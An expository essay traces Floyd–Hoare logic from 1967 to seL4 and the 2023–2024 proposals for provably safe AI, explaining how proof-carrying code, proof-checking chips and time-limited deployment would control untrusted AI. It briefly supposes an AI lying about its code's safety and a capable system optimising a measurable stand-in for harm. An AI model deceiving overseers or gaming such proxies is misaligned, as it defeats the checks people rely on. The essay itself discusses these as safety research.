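# Floyd–Hoare logic and its role in provably safe AI

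## 1967–1969: how Floyd and Hoare proved programs correct

Floyd–Hoare logic is a system of rules for proving that a computer program meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd set out the method in 1967 for programs drawn as flowcharts, and the British computer scientist C. A. R. (Tony) Hoare recast it in 1969 as a small logic for programs written as text. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, call it the most influential method of verifying programs. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have proposed that advanced AI systems carry guarantees of the same form. The value of such a guarantee would depend on what this kind of proof establishes about a program.

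Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by running it on particular cases and correcting what goes wrong, until it has worked on a reasonably wide variety of cases and they believe it will always work. Hoare described this practice in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* in 1969, and estimated that testing often took more than half the time of a project. But a routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, so a million tests would leave almost all of them unchecked. A proof can cover every input, just as the proof that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² covers every a and b. Hoare started from the premise that such proofs are possible for programs in principle, because everything a program will do in a given environment follows from its text by deduction.

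Such a proof needs organising because a program with a loop may take any number of steps. In *Checking a large routine*, Turing (1949) suggested that the programmer write down definite assertions about the machine's state at various points, and a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. A checker could then verify the assertions one at a time, and check that the quantity decreases. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, describes Floyd's 1967 paper as a rediscovery of this idea.

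### Floyd's flowcharts

A flowchart has a box for each command and arrows along which control passes from one command to the next. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd wrote on every arrow a proposition about the program's variables that was meant to hold whenever control passed along that arrow. His opening example was a program that adds the numbers a₁ to aₙ. On an arrow inside its loop he wrote, among other things, that the running total S equals the sum of a₁ through aᵢ₋₁.

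The propositions written on the arrows could still be false, so Floyd gave a verification condition for each kind of command. This is a purely logical formula whose truth guarantees that if the proposition on the arrow into the command is true when control arrives, the proposition on the arrow out is true when control leaves. For example, if the command tests whether x > 0 and the arrow into it carries P, then "P and x > 0" must imply the proposition on the "yes" arrow, and "P and not x > 0" must imply the one on the "no" arrow. Where two arrows carrying P₁ and P₂ merge, "P₁ or P₂" must imply the proposition on the outgoing arrow.

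Assignment, the command that gives a variable a new value, is more awkward because it erases the old one. Suppose 0 ≤ x ≤ y holds before the command x := x + 1, which raises x by one. Floyd's condition after the command has to represent the old value of x as an unknown: there is some x₀ such that 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ y and x = x₀ + 1.

Once all the verification conditions are proved, the argument proceeds by induction on the number of commands executed. The proposition on the entrance is true at the start by assumption, and each command preserves truth from its entrance to its exit. The proposition on the current arrow is therefore true after any number of commands, so the one on the final arrow is true if control ever gets there. Proving a finite list of formulas, one for each box, thus covers unboundedly many runs. Floyd also noticed that the programmer need only write propositions for the entrances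 and one arrow in each innermost loop. A computer could fill in the others and try to prove the conditions mechanically.

Proving what holds "if control ever gets there" doesn't show that the program will stop, so Floyd proved that separately. He attached to each arrow in the flowchart an expression whose values lie in a well-ordered set, in which no sequence can decrease forever. In the positive integers, for example, a sequence that starts at 1,000 can decrease at most 999 times. If every command lowers the value of the expression, the program must eventually stop. As with correctness, the prover checks one command at a time to reach a conclusion about the whole run.

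Floyd credited the ideas behind both kinds of proof to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. He thought his new contributions were the formal standards for proofs about programs with assignments and jumps, and the proposal that those standards could define what a programming language means, regardless of the machine it runs on.

### Hoare's rules for program text

Hoare had wanted such a definition for some years. He had led the team at the computer manufacturer Elliott Brothers that wrote an early compiler for Algol 60, and he disliked the idea that a program means whatever one company's machine does with it. Hoare (2003) recalls in *Assertions* that he found a preprint of Floyd's paper after moving to the Queen's University in Belfast in 1968, and then completely rewrote his own drafts.

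His unit of reasoning is the statement now known as a Hoare triple. Hoare wrote it P{Q}R, with the program in the middle; the modern form is {P} C {Q}. It is the claim that if P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition, what one assumes before the run, and Q is the postcondition, what one may rely on after it. Programs in text form grow out of smaller programs by a few constructions, and Hoare supplied a rule for each, so that the proof can follow the build of the program. Assignment comes first:

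```
{P₀} x := f {P}      where P₀ is P with f in place of every x
```

In words: whatever is to be true of x after the assignment must be true of f before it. The axiom runs backwards, from the postcondition to the precondition, and most people expect the opposite. Take the command x := x + 1 and suppose that x ≤ 10 is wanted afterwards. Putting x + 1 in place of x gives

```
{x + 1 ≤ 10} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}
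```

which is plainly right, since the value that x has after the command is the very value that x + 1 had before it. Substituting in the forward direction would turn the precondition x ≤ 10 into the postcondition x + 1 ≤ 10, and that is false: start with x = 10, and x ends up as 11. Nor can one simply record that x now equals x + 1, which is true of no number. A forward rule has to keep track of the lost old value, as Floyd's did. Hoare's needs nothing but the replacement of one piece of text by another, and he pointed out how easy it is to check that a given line fits the pattern. He did have to assume that working out the value of f changes no variable on the side. Apt and Olderog trace the backward axiom itself to the doctoral thesis of J. King.

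The rules of consequence connect triples with ordinary mathematics:

```
from {P} C {Q} and Q implies S,  infer {P} C {S}
from {P} C {Q} and S implies P,  infer {S} C {Q}
```

A prover may always claim less about the result or assume more about the starting state. For instance, since x = 3 implies x + 1 ≤ 10, the triple above yields {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}. The prover must also prove such implications, using arithmetic or the rules for whatever other data the program handles.

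The rule of composition joins two commands that run one after the other, provided that the postcondition of the earlier command is the precondition of the later one:

```
from {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q},  infer {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}
```

That leaves loops. To execute "while B do C", a computer tests the condition B; if B is false the loop is over, and otherwise the computer runs C and tests B again. Hoare's rule is

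```
from {P and B} C {P},  infer {P} while B do C {P and not B}
```

P is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The prover only has to show that if P and B are both true before a pass, P is true after it. P is then still true when the loop exits, however many passes it makes, even none. B is false at that point, because otherwise the loop would have continued.

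### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example program finds the quotient q and remainder r of x divided by y. It repeatedly subtracts y from x until what is left is less than y. All variables are nonnegative integers.

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

For x = 7 and y = 2 the run goes as follows.

| Moment | r | q | r + y·q | Is y ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
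| before the loop | 7 | 0 | 7 + 2·0 = 7 | yes |
| after one pass | 5 | 1 | 5 + 2·1 = 7 | yes |
| after two passes | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2·2 = 7 | yes |
| after three passes | 1 | 3 | 1 + 2·3 = 7 | no, so the loop ends |

Both variables change on every pass, but r + y·q equals 7, the value of x, at the beginning and end of each pass. The invariant is therefore x = r + y·q. It fails briefly in the middle of each pass, when the program has lowered r but not yet raised q (after the first subtraction, r + y·q is 5 + 2·0). This doesn't affect the proof, because the rule for loops concerns only the beginning and end of a pass. Finding the invariant is the only step here that takes insight.

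Hoare's own proof, given below in modern notation, covers every case, not just the one in the table. In it, J stands for the invariant, x = r + y·q. K is J with 1 + q in place of q, which gives x = r + y·(1 + q). L is K with r − y in place of r, which gives x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q).

| Line | Rule used | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | true implies x = x + y·0 |
| 2 | assignment | {x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0} |
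| 3 | assignment | {x = r + y·0} q := 0 {J} |
| 4 | consequence, from 1 and 2 | {true} r := x {x = r + y·0} |
| 5 | composition, from 4 and 3 | {true} r := x; q := 0 {J} |
| 6 | arithmetic | J and y ≤ r together imply L |
| 7 | assignment | {L} r := r − y {K} |
| 8 | assignment | {K} q := 1 + q {J} |
| 9 | composition, from 7 and 8 | {L} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {J} |
| 10 | consequence, from 6 and 9 | {J and y ≤ r} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {J} |
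| 11 | while rule, from 10 | {J} the whole loop {J and not y ≤ r} |
| 12 | composition, from 5 and 11 | {true} the whole program {J and not y ≤ r} |

Lines 1 to 5 establish the invariant when the loop begins. The precondition "true" means that the program assumes nothing about its inputs except that they are nonnegative integers. Lines 6 to 10 show that one pass preserves the invariant, and they are easiest to read from the bottom up. Starting from J after the pass, applying the assignment axiom to q := 1 + q gives K, and applying it to r := r − y then gives L. Line 6 derives L from the invariant by multiplying out. This derivation subtracts y from r and adds it back, which is valid for nonnegative integers only if y ≤ r, and the loop test guarantees this. Line 12 shows that, for every x and y, the remainder is less than the divisor, and the remainder plus the divisor times the quotient equals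 the number divided. Hoare wrote that this proof, like all formal proofs, was "excessively tedious", and he expected general rules to shorten such work.

### A divisor of zero

Now let y be 0 and x be 7. The test 0 ≤ 7 succeeds, so the program subtracts 0 from r, which leaves r at 7, and raises q to 1. The test succeeds again, and the loop never ends. The states (r, q) are (7, 0), (7, 1), (7, 2) and so on, and the invariant is true in each of them because 7 = 7 + 0·q for every q.

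The proof is correct, and line 12 covers every case, including y = 0. In that case its postcondition includes "not 0 ≤ r", which no nonnegative integer satisfies. The triple is still true because it only describes the state in which C finishes, and when y is 0, C never finishes. In fact, any postcondition can be proved of a program that never stops. For example, "while 0 = 0 do x := x" loops forever. Each pass preserves the invariant "true", so the while rule gives the postcondition "true, and not 0 = 0". This is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything, so the rule of consequence lets us derive any postcondition we like.

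Hoare's rules establish partial correctness, which means that any result the program produces is right. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. Hoare described the division theorem as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition of correctness and noted that his axioms gave no basis for proving termination. A program may fail to finish because it loops forever, runs out of storage or time, or exceeds the range of numbers the machine can hold, and ruling all of these out would require knowing the details of the machine. So, except for proving the absence of infinite loops, he thought it probably better to prove that the result is right if the program finishes, and let the machine give a warning when it had to abandon a run. For division by zero, the warning might take a long time, because it would appear only when q outgrew the machine's range, and it would never appear on a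 machine whose numbers wrap round to 0.

The repair is short, and Apt and Olderog give it in full. Add the precondition y > 0, and strengthen the invariant to "r ≥ 0 and y > 0 and x = r + y·q". Then pick a whole-number quantity that can never be negative while the invariant holds, and prove that every pass lowers it. The remainder r will do. Write z for the value of r at the start of a pass; the new obligation is

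```
{invariant and y ≤ r and r = z} r := r − y; q := 1 + q {r < z}
```

Working backwards from r < z, we find that the assignment to q leaves the condition unchanged and the assignment to r turns it into r − y < z. Since r = z at the start, this reduces to y > 0. When that holds, r falls on every pass, as in the run for 7 and 2, where it goes 7, 5, 3, 1. A nonnegative integer cannot keep falling for ever, so the loop must end. When y = 0, the proof fails at this step because subtracting y leaves r unchanged, and the loop never ends.

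Oddly, Hoare's paper needed this repair although Floyd's did not. Floyd's last example is the same division algorithm, with the condition Y > 0 on the entrance to the flowchart and a decreasing quantity on every arrow. Because he required a decrease at every command, his quantity was a pair, made up of X − Q and a counter for the position in the program. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre redoes the example for a modern verification tool. He calls the pair unnecessarily complex and uses the remainder r, which has to decrease only once per pass through the loop. In *Assertions*, Hoare later reprinted the division program as the first he ever proved correct, and added the missing opening condition that the divisor is greater than zero.

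### What Hoare owed to Floyd

Hoare introduced his rules as "essentially due to Floyd", applied to texts instead of flowcharts, and repeated in his acknowledgments that the formal treatment of program execution clearly derived from Floyd. He claimed two contributions of his own, but did not include the logic that now bears his name.

Hoare's axioms offered a way to leave parts of a programming language deliberately undefined. For example, machines differ in what they do when a sum exceeds the largest number they can store: the program may halt, the result may stay at the maximum, or it may wrap round to 0. Hoare wrote down nine axioms of arithmetic that hold under all three treatments and for the ordinary integers. His proof of the division program uses only these axioms for its arithmetic, so it holds on all of these machines. A programmer who relies on one treatment adds its axiom, such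 as max + 1 = 0 for wrapping round, and must list it among the program's preconditions so that anyone moving the program to another machine will see it.

Hoare also claimed to have surveyed the benefits of the approach for proving programs and defining languages. He described the formal material as merely expository, a "minute proportion" of what remained to be done, and listed many features of real languages that his rules did not yet cover. Apt and Olderog consider the step from flowcharts to text much more important than he did. It opened the way to handling programs that flowcharts do not readily express, such as procedures that call themselves, and it allowed a programmer to fix the precondition and postcondition first and then look for a program that satisfies both.

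Hoare later took back part of the survey. In 1969 he had recommended proof as the remedy for the cost and unreliability of testing. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) says his basic mistake was to set proof and testing in opposition, since both provide evidence that a program is correct. He also thought he had misjudged how testing works, because much of its value lies in its effect on programmers, who either learn from failed tests to be careful or leave the profession.

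## 1969–2022: what a correctness proof leaves out, and how the logic became a tool

Hoare described the limits of his method in the paper that introduced its rules. If a language allowed the evaluation of an expression to change a variable, the prover had to show in each case that this did not happen. Hoare had no rules yet for arrays, subroutines, input and output, or parallel execution, but he foresaw no great difficulty with them as long as the programming language stayed simple. He did expect real difficulty with jumps, which send control to another place in the program text, and with pointers, variables that hold the memory addresses of other data. If two pointers p and q hold the same address, and the value stored there is 3, then storing 5 at p's address also changes the value at q's. But the assignment axiom only replaces text that mentions p, so it would let a prover conclude that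 the value at q's address is still 3.

A user can rely on even a flawless proof for a real run only if he can describe what he wants rigorously, as assertions about the values of variables, and if the compiler and hardware satisfy the axioms the proof relies on. Hoare thought the second condition could also be proved, starting from axioms about the hardware's circuits. With program, compiler and hardware all proved correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He offered no comparable method for the first condition. He also warned that program proving would be hard even for very able programmers and might suit only simple designs, since reliability "can be purchased only at the price of simplicity".

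### What no rules can do

Some limits remain under any set of rules. The command x := x changes nothing, so the triple {true} x := x {Q} is true exactly when Q holds for all values of its variables. If Q can be any statement of arithmetic, an algorithm that decided every triple would also decide every statement of arithmetic. No such algorithm exists. Apt and Olderog explain that, by a theorem Alfred Tarski published in 1936, no mechanical procedure can even list all the truths of arithmetic.

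Loops cause the same trouble even when the assertions are trivial. The triple {true} C {false} holds exactly when C runs forever from every starting state. An algorithm that decided such triples would have to decide which programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. A tool can still prove particular programs correct, but every reliable tool will fail to give an answer for some programs.

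Hoare's rules alone cannot prove every true triple. Apt and Olderog give a small example: {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment axiom yields {0 ≠ 1} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. To finish, the prover needs "true implies 0 ≠ 1", which Hoare's rules cannot prove because it is a fact about numbers, not programs. Adding axioms of arithmetic would settle this case, but by Tarski's theorem no list of axioms that a machine could recognise would settle every case.

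Stephen Cook separated the two kinds of difficulty in 1978. He supposed that the prover could consult an oracle, an imaginary source that correctly answers whether any given formula is true. The oracle is not enough, because the assertion language may be unable to express the invariant a proof needs. A language with addition but no multiplication, for instance, cannot express the invariant of the division program. Cook therefore also required the language to be expressive, meaning that for every precondition P and program C, some formula describes exactly the states in which C can finish after starting from a state that satisfies P. With both, Hoare's rules can prove every triple that is true in the sense of partial correctness, for programs built from assignments, sequences, conditionals and while loops. Logicians call this relative completeness.

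The theorem shows that the rules cover everything needed to reason about programs themselves, leaving only the arithmetic and the search for invariants. It gives little practical help with that search. A suitable invariant always exists, namely a formula that describes all the states from which the loop, if it finishes, ends with Q true. But Apt and Olderog call such formulas unnatural when written out in arithmetic, and describe using them as "an overkill".

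### Two objections to program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked the idea that proofs could do for programs what they do for mathematics. (Floyd had credited Perlis with some of his ideas.) They argued that mathematicians rarely write out formal deductions. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining its proof to colleagues, refereeing it, restating it and using it elsewhere, and in doing so they find errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Nobody would examine a program proof this way, they argued, because program proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", which he can only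 take on faith. They doubted that a verifier would ever return that word for a real program.

Machine checking answers much of this. A proof checker is a small program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules, however long or tedious the proof is. People need to scrutinise only the checker and the statement of the theorem. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), and later said that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thought it compared sensible engineers who ignore verification with only the most naive advocates of verification, though he admitted that there were quite a few such advocates.

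De Millo and colleagues also argued that the requirements for a program start out informal, while the program is formal, so somebody has to make an informal step between them. A checker does not help with that step. They also pointed out that real programs change all the time, and saw no reason why a proof should carry over to a program that differs by a single line.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to verification in principle. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not those of a program, which acts as a cause in a physical machine. He reasoned that we know what physical things will do only from experience, which is uncertain, so a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

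*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Jon Barwise, reviews the angry exchange that followed. Barwise reports that three defenders of verification, Bevier, Smith and Young, treated it as a physical science that aims at accurate prediction. They thought the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart was too small to matter. Dobson and Randell granted that nobody can prove "this program will execute correctly", and accused verifiers of overselling their work. Barwise thought people on both sides had confused things with mathematical models of them. A correctness theorem is about a model of the computer and applies to the machine as far as the model fits, as in any applied mathematics. He considered models of computers better than most, since people build computers and understand them fairly well.

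All these replies concede Fetzer's logical point and dispute how much it matters. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the argument valid only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Barwise was more worried that a program may correctly carry out an algorithm that is wrong for the place where it runs. Ruling this out requires a reliable model of the program's surroundings, including its users and what they believe and want. He thought modelling the computer or the solar system was easy by comparison.

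### Verification conditions by machine

Checking a proof by machine still leaves somebody to write it. Edsger Dijkstra's work of 1975 on weakest preconditions showed how a computer could take over much of the writing. The weakest precondition of a program C for a postcondition Q is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that C finishes with Q true. For an assignment, Hoare's replacement of text produces it. For two commands in a row, one finds the weakest precondition of the later command and uses it as the postcondition of the earlier one. Here is the method applied to a program that swaps x and y, starting from the bottom line:

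```
{y = b and x = a}   t := x;
{y = b and t = a}   x := y;
{x = b and t = a}   y := t
{x = b and y = a}
```

If the programmer's own precondition is "x = a and y = b", the only thing left to prove is that it implies the top line. That implication is the program's verification condition.

Loops have no such recipe. Dijkstra's weakest precondition for a loop is an infinite list of alternatives, one for each number of passes, so practical tools require the programmer to supply an invariant. They generate three conditions: the invariant holds when the loop begins, each pass preserves it, and it implies the postcondition once the loop test fails. In the division proof, only the two lines of arithmetic and one trivial condition remain to be proved. Frade and Pinto (2008), in *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs*, date tools of this kind to the 1970s.

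Dafny, a programming language that Rustan Leino developed at Microsoft Research, builds the method into everyday programming. In Dafny the division program looks like this:

```
method Divide(x: nat, y: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires y > 0
  ensures x == r + y*q && r < y
{
  r := x;  q := 0;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y*q
    decreases r
  { r := r - y;  q := 1 + q; }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, the "ensures" line is the postcondition, and "decreases" names the quantity that must fall on every pass. Dafny turns the annotated text into verification conditions and sends them to a solver, which searches for values that would make a condition false. If the solver shows that none exist, it has proved the condition. It may also fail to prove a true condition, and the programmer then has to add intermediate assertions to guide it.

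Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In the 1990s George Necula used this difference to develop proof-carrying code, which lets a computer run software from a source it doesn't trust. The software arrives with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification, for example that it reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. As Frade and Pinto describe it, the producer's compiler can generate the proof along with the compiled code. The receiving computer generates the verification conditions itself from the code it receives, and checks that the proof establishes them. The recipient therefore need not trust the producer, the compiler or the theorem prover. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the check succeeds only if the altered code still meets the specification. The proof guarantees only what the specification states, so a program can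 respect every limit on memory and still compute the wrong answer.

### seL4: the price of a large proof

The best-documented large-scale test of these methods is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification describes. They first proved that a detailed design implements the specification, and then that the C code implements the design. They describe the main body of the proof as showing Hoare triples, and about 80% of the properties they proved concern the preservation of invariants. They also proved that every call to the kernel finishes.

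The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof has 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. The proof also required keeping the kernel simple. The team banned some features of C, including jumps, and kept to a single processor because they considered proofs about parallel programs much harder than proofs about sequential ones, a point on which Hoare's forecast had been too hopeful.

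The work uncovered 144 defects in the C code. Student projects and a port to another type of processor had already uncovered 16. Many were simple mistakes, but quite a few could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

De Millo and his co-authors were wrong that "VERIFIED" would never appear, but partly right about the difficulty of re-verifying a program after changes. One new system call took a day to design and program, and less than a week of one person's time to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and took about a person-year of new proof work. Still, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the proofs were kept up to date for almost a decade, as they and the specifications grew to 480,000 lines.

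In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. By 2014 they had also shown that the compiled program matches the C code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler, but the other assumptions remained. The step from what users want to the specification also remained informal, and Klein and colleagues concede that the proof does not guarantee that the specified behaviour is what users expect. They argue that the specification is easier to reason about than the C code and is a third of its size when both are written in the same notation.

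This record allows a test of Fetzer's objection. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including their assumptions about hardware and compilers. Fetzer's argument would lead one to expect failures there, but the contrast with the verified code also shows how much risk the proof removed. A defect here means a departure from the specification, so the count excludes unwanted behaviour that the specification allows. Outside researchers found something similar when they used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Paulson notes that the bugs they found were in its unverified parts.

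### Hoare's verdict in 2009

In 1968 Hoare expected that industry would not widely use his method until after he retired, and it had not done so when he retired in 1999. The software industry finally became interested because of attacks by hackers, who exploit flaws that no reasonable testing would find. Hoare had expected that a fatal accident, perhaps with an expensive lawsuit, would persuade software managers. But after a bug destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996, the managers' first response was to test more. He thought this reasonable, because a test of the faulty code would have exposed the error.

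Hoare had also wrongly expected in 1969 that people would prove verification conditions using standard logic. He roughly estimated that by 2009 faster computers and better algorithms had made automated proof a trillion times more powerful, and researchers found it easier to use the tools than to do without them. At Microsoft, he discovered that programmers were already putting assertions throughout their code, but they used them to catch errors during overnight tests, not to prove anything.

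Hoare hoped that programming errors would one day become insignificant. Even then, he wrote, engineers would sometimes decide that a precise specification is not worth producing and that testing is enough. He also wrote that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself".

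## 2023–2024: the proposals for provably safe AI and the objections to them

Hoare's warning about errors in the specification concerned programs whose purpose engineers could hope to write down, such as dividing two numbers or running a computer. The proposals for provably safe AI would require proofs about systems that might act almost anywhere. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which had seventeen authors including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader framework.

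Neither paper names Floyd or Hoare in its main text, but both proposals draw on their ideas through the tools. Tegmark and Omohundro build their plan on proof-carrying code and describe how users of Dafny supply preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent and the new one to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model consists of the preconditions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

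### Code that carries its own proof

With proof-carrying code, the recipient doesn't have to trust the producer, which in this plan would be an AI. Even a hostile AI that lies about whether its code is safe cannot prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore give AI most of the work that made seL4 so expensive. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions, and the proof checker would not involve AI. An existing checker for the Metamath proof system is about 300 lines of Python.

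They expected AI to make the search for proofs manageable, partly by dividing proofs into pieces. If each symbol in a proof has two possible values, there are 2²ⁿ candidate proofs of length 2n, but only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates to try if the proof splits into two halves that can be searched separately. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of about a trillion. The saving depends on finding the statement that ends the first half and begins the second, which corresponds to R in Hoare's rule of composition.

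Proofs offer protection only if something stops unproved code from running. In the 2023 plan, computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers run only programs that have a valid proof of compliance with the machine's own specification. Suppose a terrorist group wants to design a virus with AI, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design software, the chips, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. Chips might also need a steady supply of digital tokens, so a regulator could shut down AI systems by withholding the tokens.

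Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, a view they call controversial. The insides of a language model look too messy to verify. Networks are good at learning because training can improve them through many small adjustments, whereas a search through all possible Python programs can't proceed that way. They argue that once training ends, ordinary code could do the same job as efficiently. Either the AI would write out what it knows as code, or another AI would extract the algorithms from the trained network. They concede that an AI may not be able to write out its own knowledge until it reaches AGI, which may be too late.

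### Does every unproved system have a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that cannot be proved can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well find a way to do so.

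The theorem supports a weaker claim. If a property can't be proved from the axioms, it fails in some model of them, but that model need not be the real machine. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and rises by 2 at every step will never show 7. If safety means never showing 7, and the axioms state only that the counter starts at 0 and rises at every step, then safety can't be proved, because the axioms also fit a counter that rises by 1 and reaches 7. The proof is missing because the axioms omit the size of the step, and an attacker has nothing to exploit in the real counter.

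The claim that every safe system has a proof of its safety is true for a completely described finite machine, and this can be shown without Gödel's completeness theorem. One could list every state the machine can reach. If none is unsafe, the list is itself a proof. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the list may be too long for any computer to write or check. A good invariant sometimes gives a much shorter proof, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever find a proof.

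Omohundro has since added a more practical argument, that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. This seems the better reason to want proofs. Verification exposed defects in seL4's carefully written code, which supports the argument.

Even a short, correct proof depends on its assumptions. The proposed hardware would check cryptographic signatures as well as proofs. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses had always been there in the underlying mathematics.

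### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues put the assumptions about the world into the definition of a guarantee. Without a world model, they point out, one can only verify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, while people mostly care about what the outputs cause. Their formal definition has four parts:

- The policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed and done so far.
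- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model, and returns a number from 0 to 1.
- The verifier V computes or estimates that number, and returns a set of possible values, such as a range.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies within permitted limits, which society should ideally set by collective deliberation. For instance, ψ might be the lowest probability, across all distributions the model allows, that a warehouse robot finishes a shift without hitting anyone. If the minimum permitted value is 0.9999 and the verifier shows that ψ lies between 0.99999 and 1, the robot qualifies.

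The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish the guarantee for the network or for each of its outputs. The definition even allows estimates that become exact only with unlimited computing time. For strong guarantees, however, the paper calls for either a proven bound on the probability of failure or a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked.

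The paper does not compare this definition with a Hoare triple, but the parts correspond fairly well:

| Hoare triple {P} C {Q} | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| program C | policy π |
| precondition P, and the axioms for the language and machine | world model m |
| postcondition Q | specification ψ |
| proof and proof checker | verifier V |

The match is close for code translation and looser elsewhere. A triple is either true or false, while ψ can take any value from 0 to 1. A precondition describes the state before the program starts, and the program's own commands make every change after that. A world model has to cover what the weather, other drivers and attackers might do after every action. Safety must also hold throughout a run, so it is more like the propositions Floyd wrote on every arrow of a flowchart than like a postcondition. The approach shares a weakness with partial correctness,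 under which a program that never finishes satisfies every postcondition. A robot that never moves likewise satisfies the requirement to hit nobody.

A footnote in the paper estimates the cost of an imperfect world model. Suppose that the verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

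```
probability that the specification holds in the real world ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

With ε = 10⁻⁶, this gives a probability of about 0.99 for 10⁴ steps and about 0.37 for 10⁶ steps. At one step per second, those runs would last under three hours and nearly twelve days. The true probability may be higher, since many errors in a model would be harmless.

The formula holds if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε. For example, with ε = 0.1 and n = 2, a tenth of all runs could go wrong at step one and a different tenth at step two. The chance of a run without errors would then be 0.8, less than the 0.81 that the formula gives. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the two bounds almost agree at 10⁴ steps, but the weaker one falls to 0 at 10⁶ steps.

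Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, but a hundred runs of 10⁴ steps carry as much total risk as one run of 10⁶ unless engineers improve the model between runs. No proof about the policy can supply ε, which has to come from experience of how well the model fits the world. Fetzer's objection to program proofs therefore applies here too, although the bound quantifies the uncertainty.

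### Specifying harm

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticized both proposals on practical grounds, as did Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given feedback on the 2024 proposal. Nora Ammann, who co-authored that proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), but not on behalf of her co-authors.

Dalrymple and colleagues had themselves explained why harm is hard to specify. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient and what happens next. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary cases but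 fail once a capable system optimises for it. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because even unlimited data usually fit several different sets of preferences.

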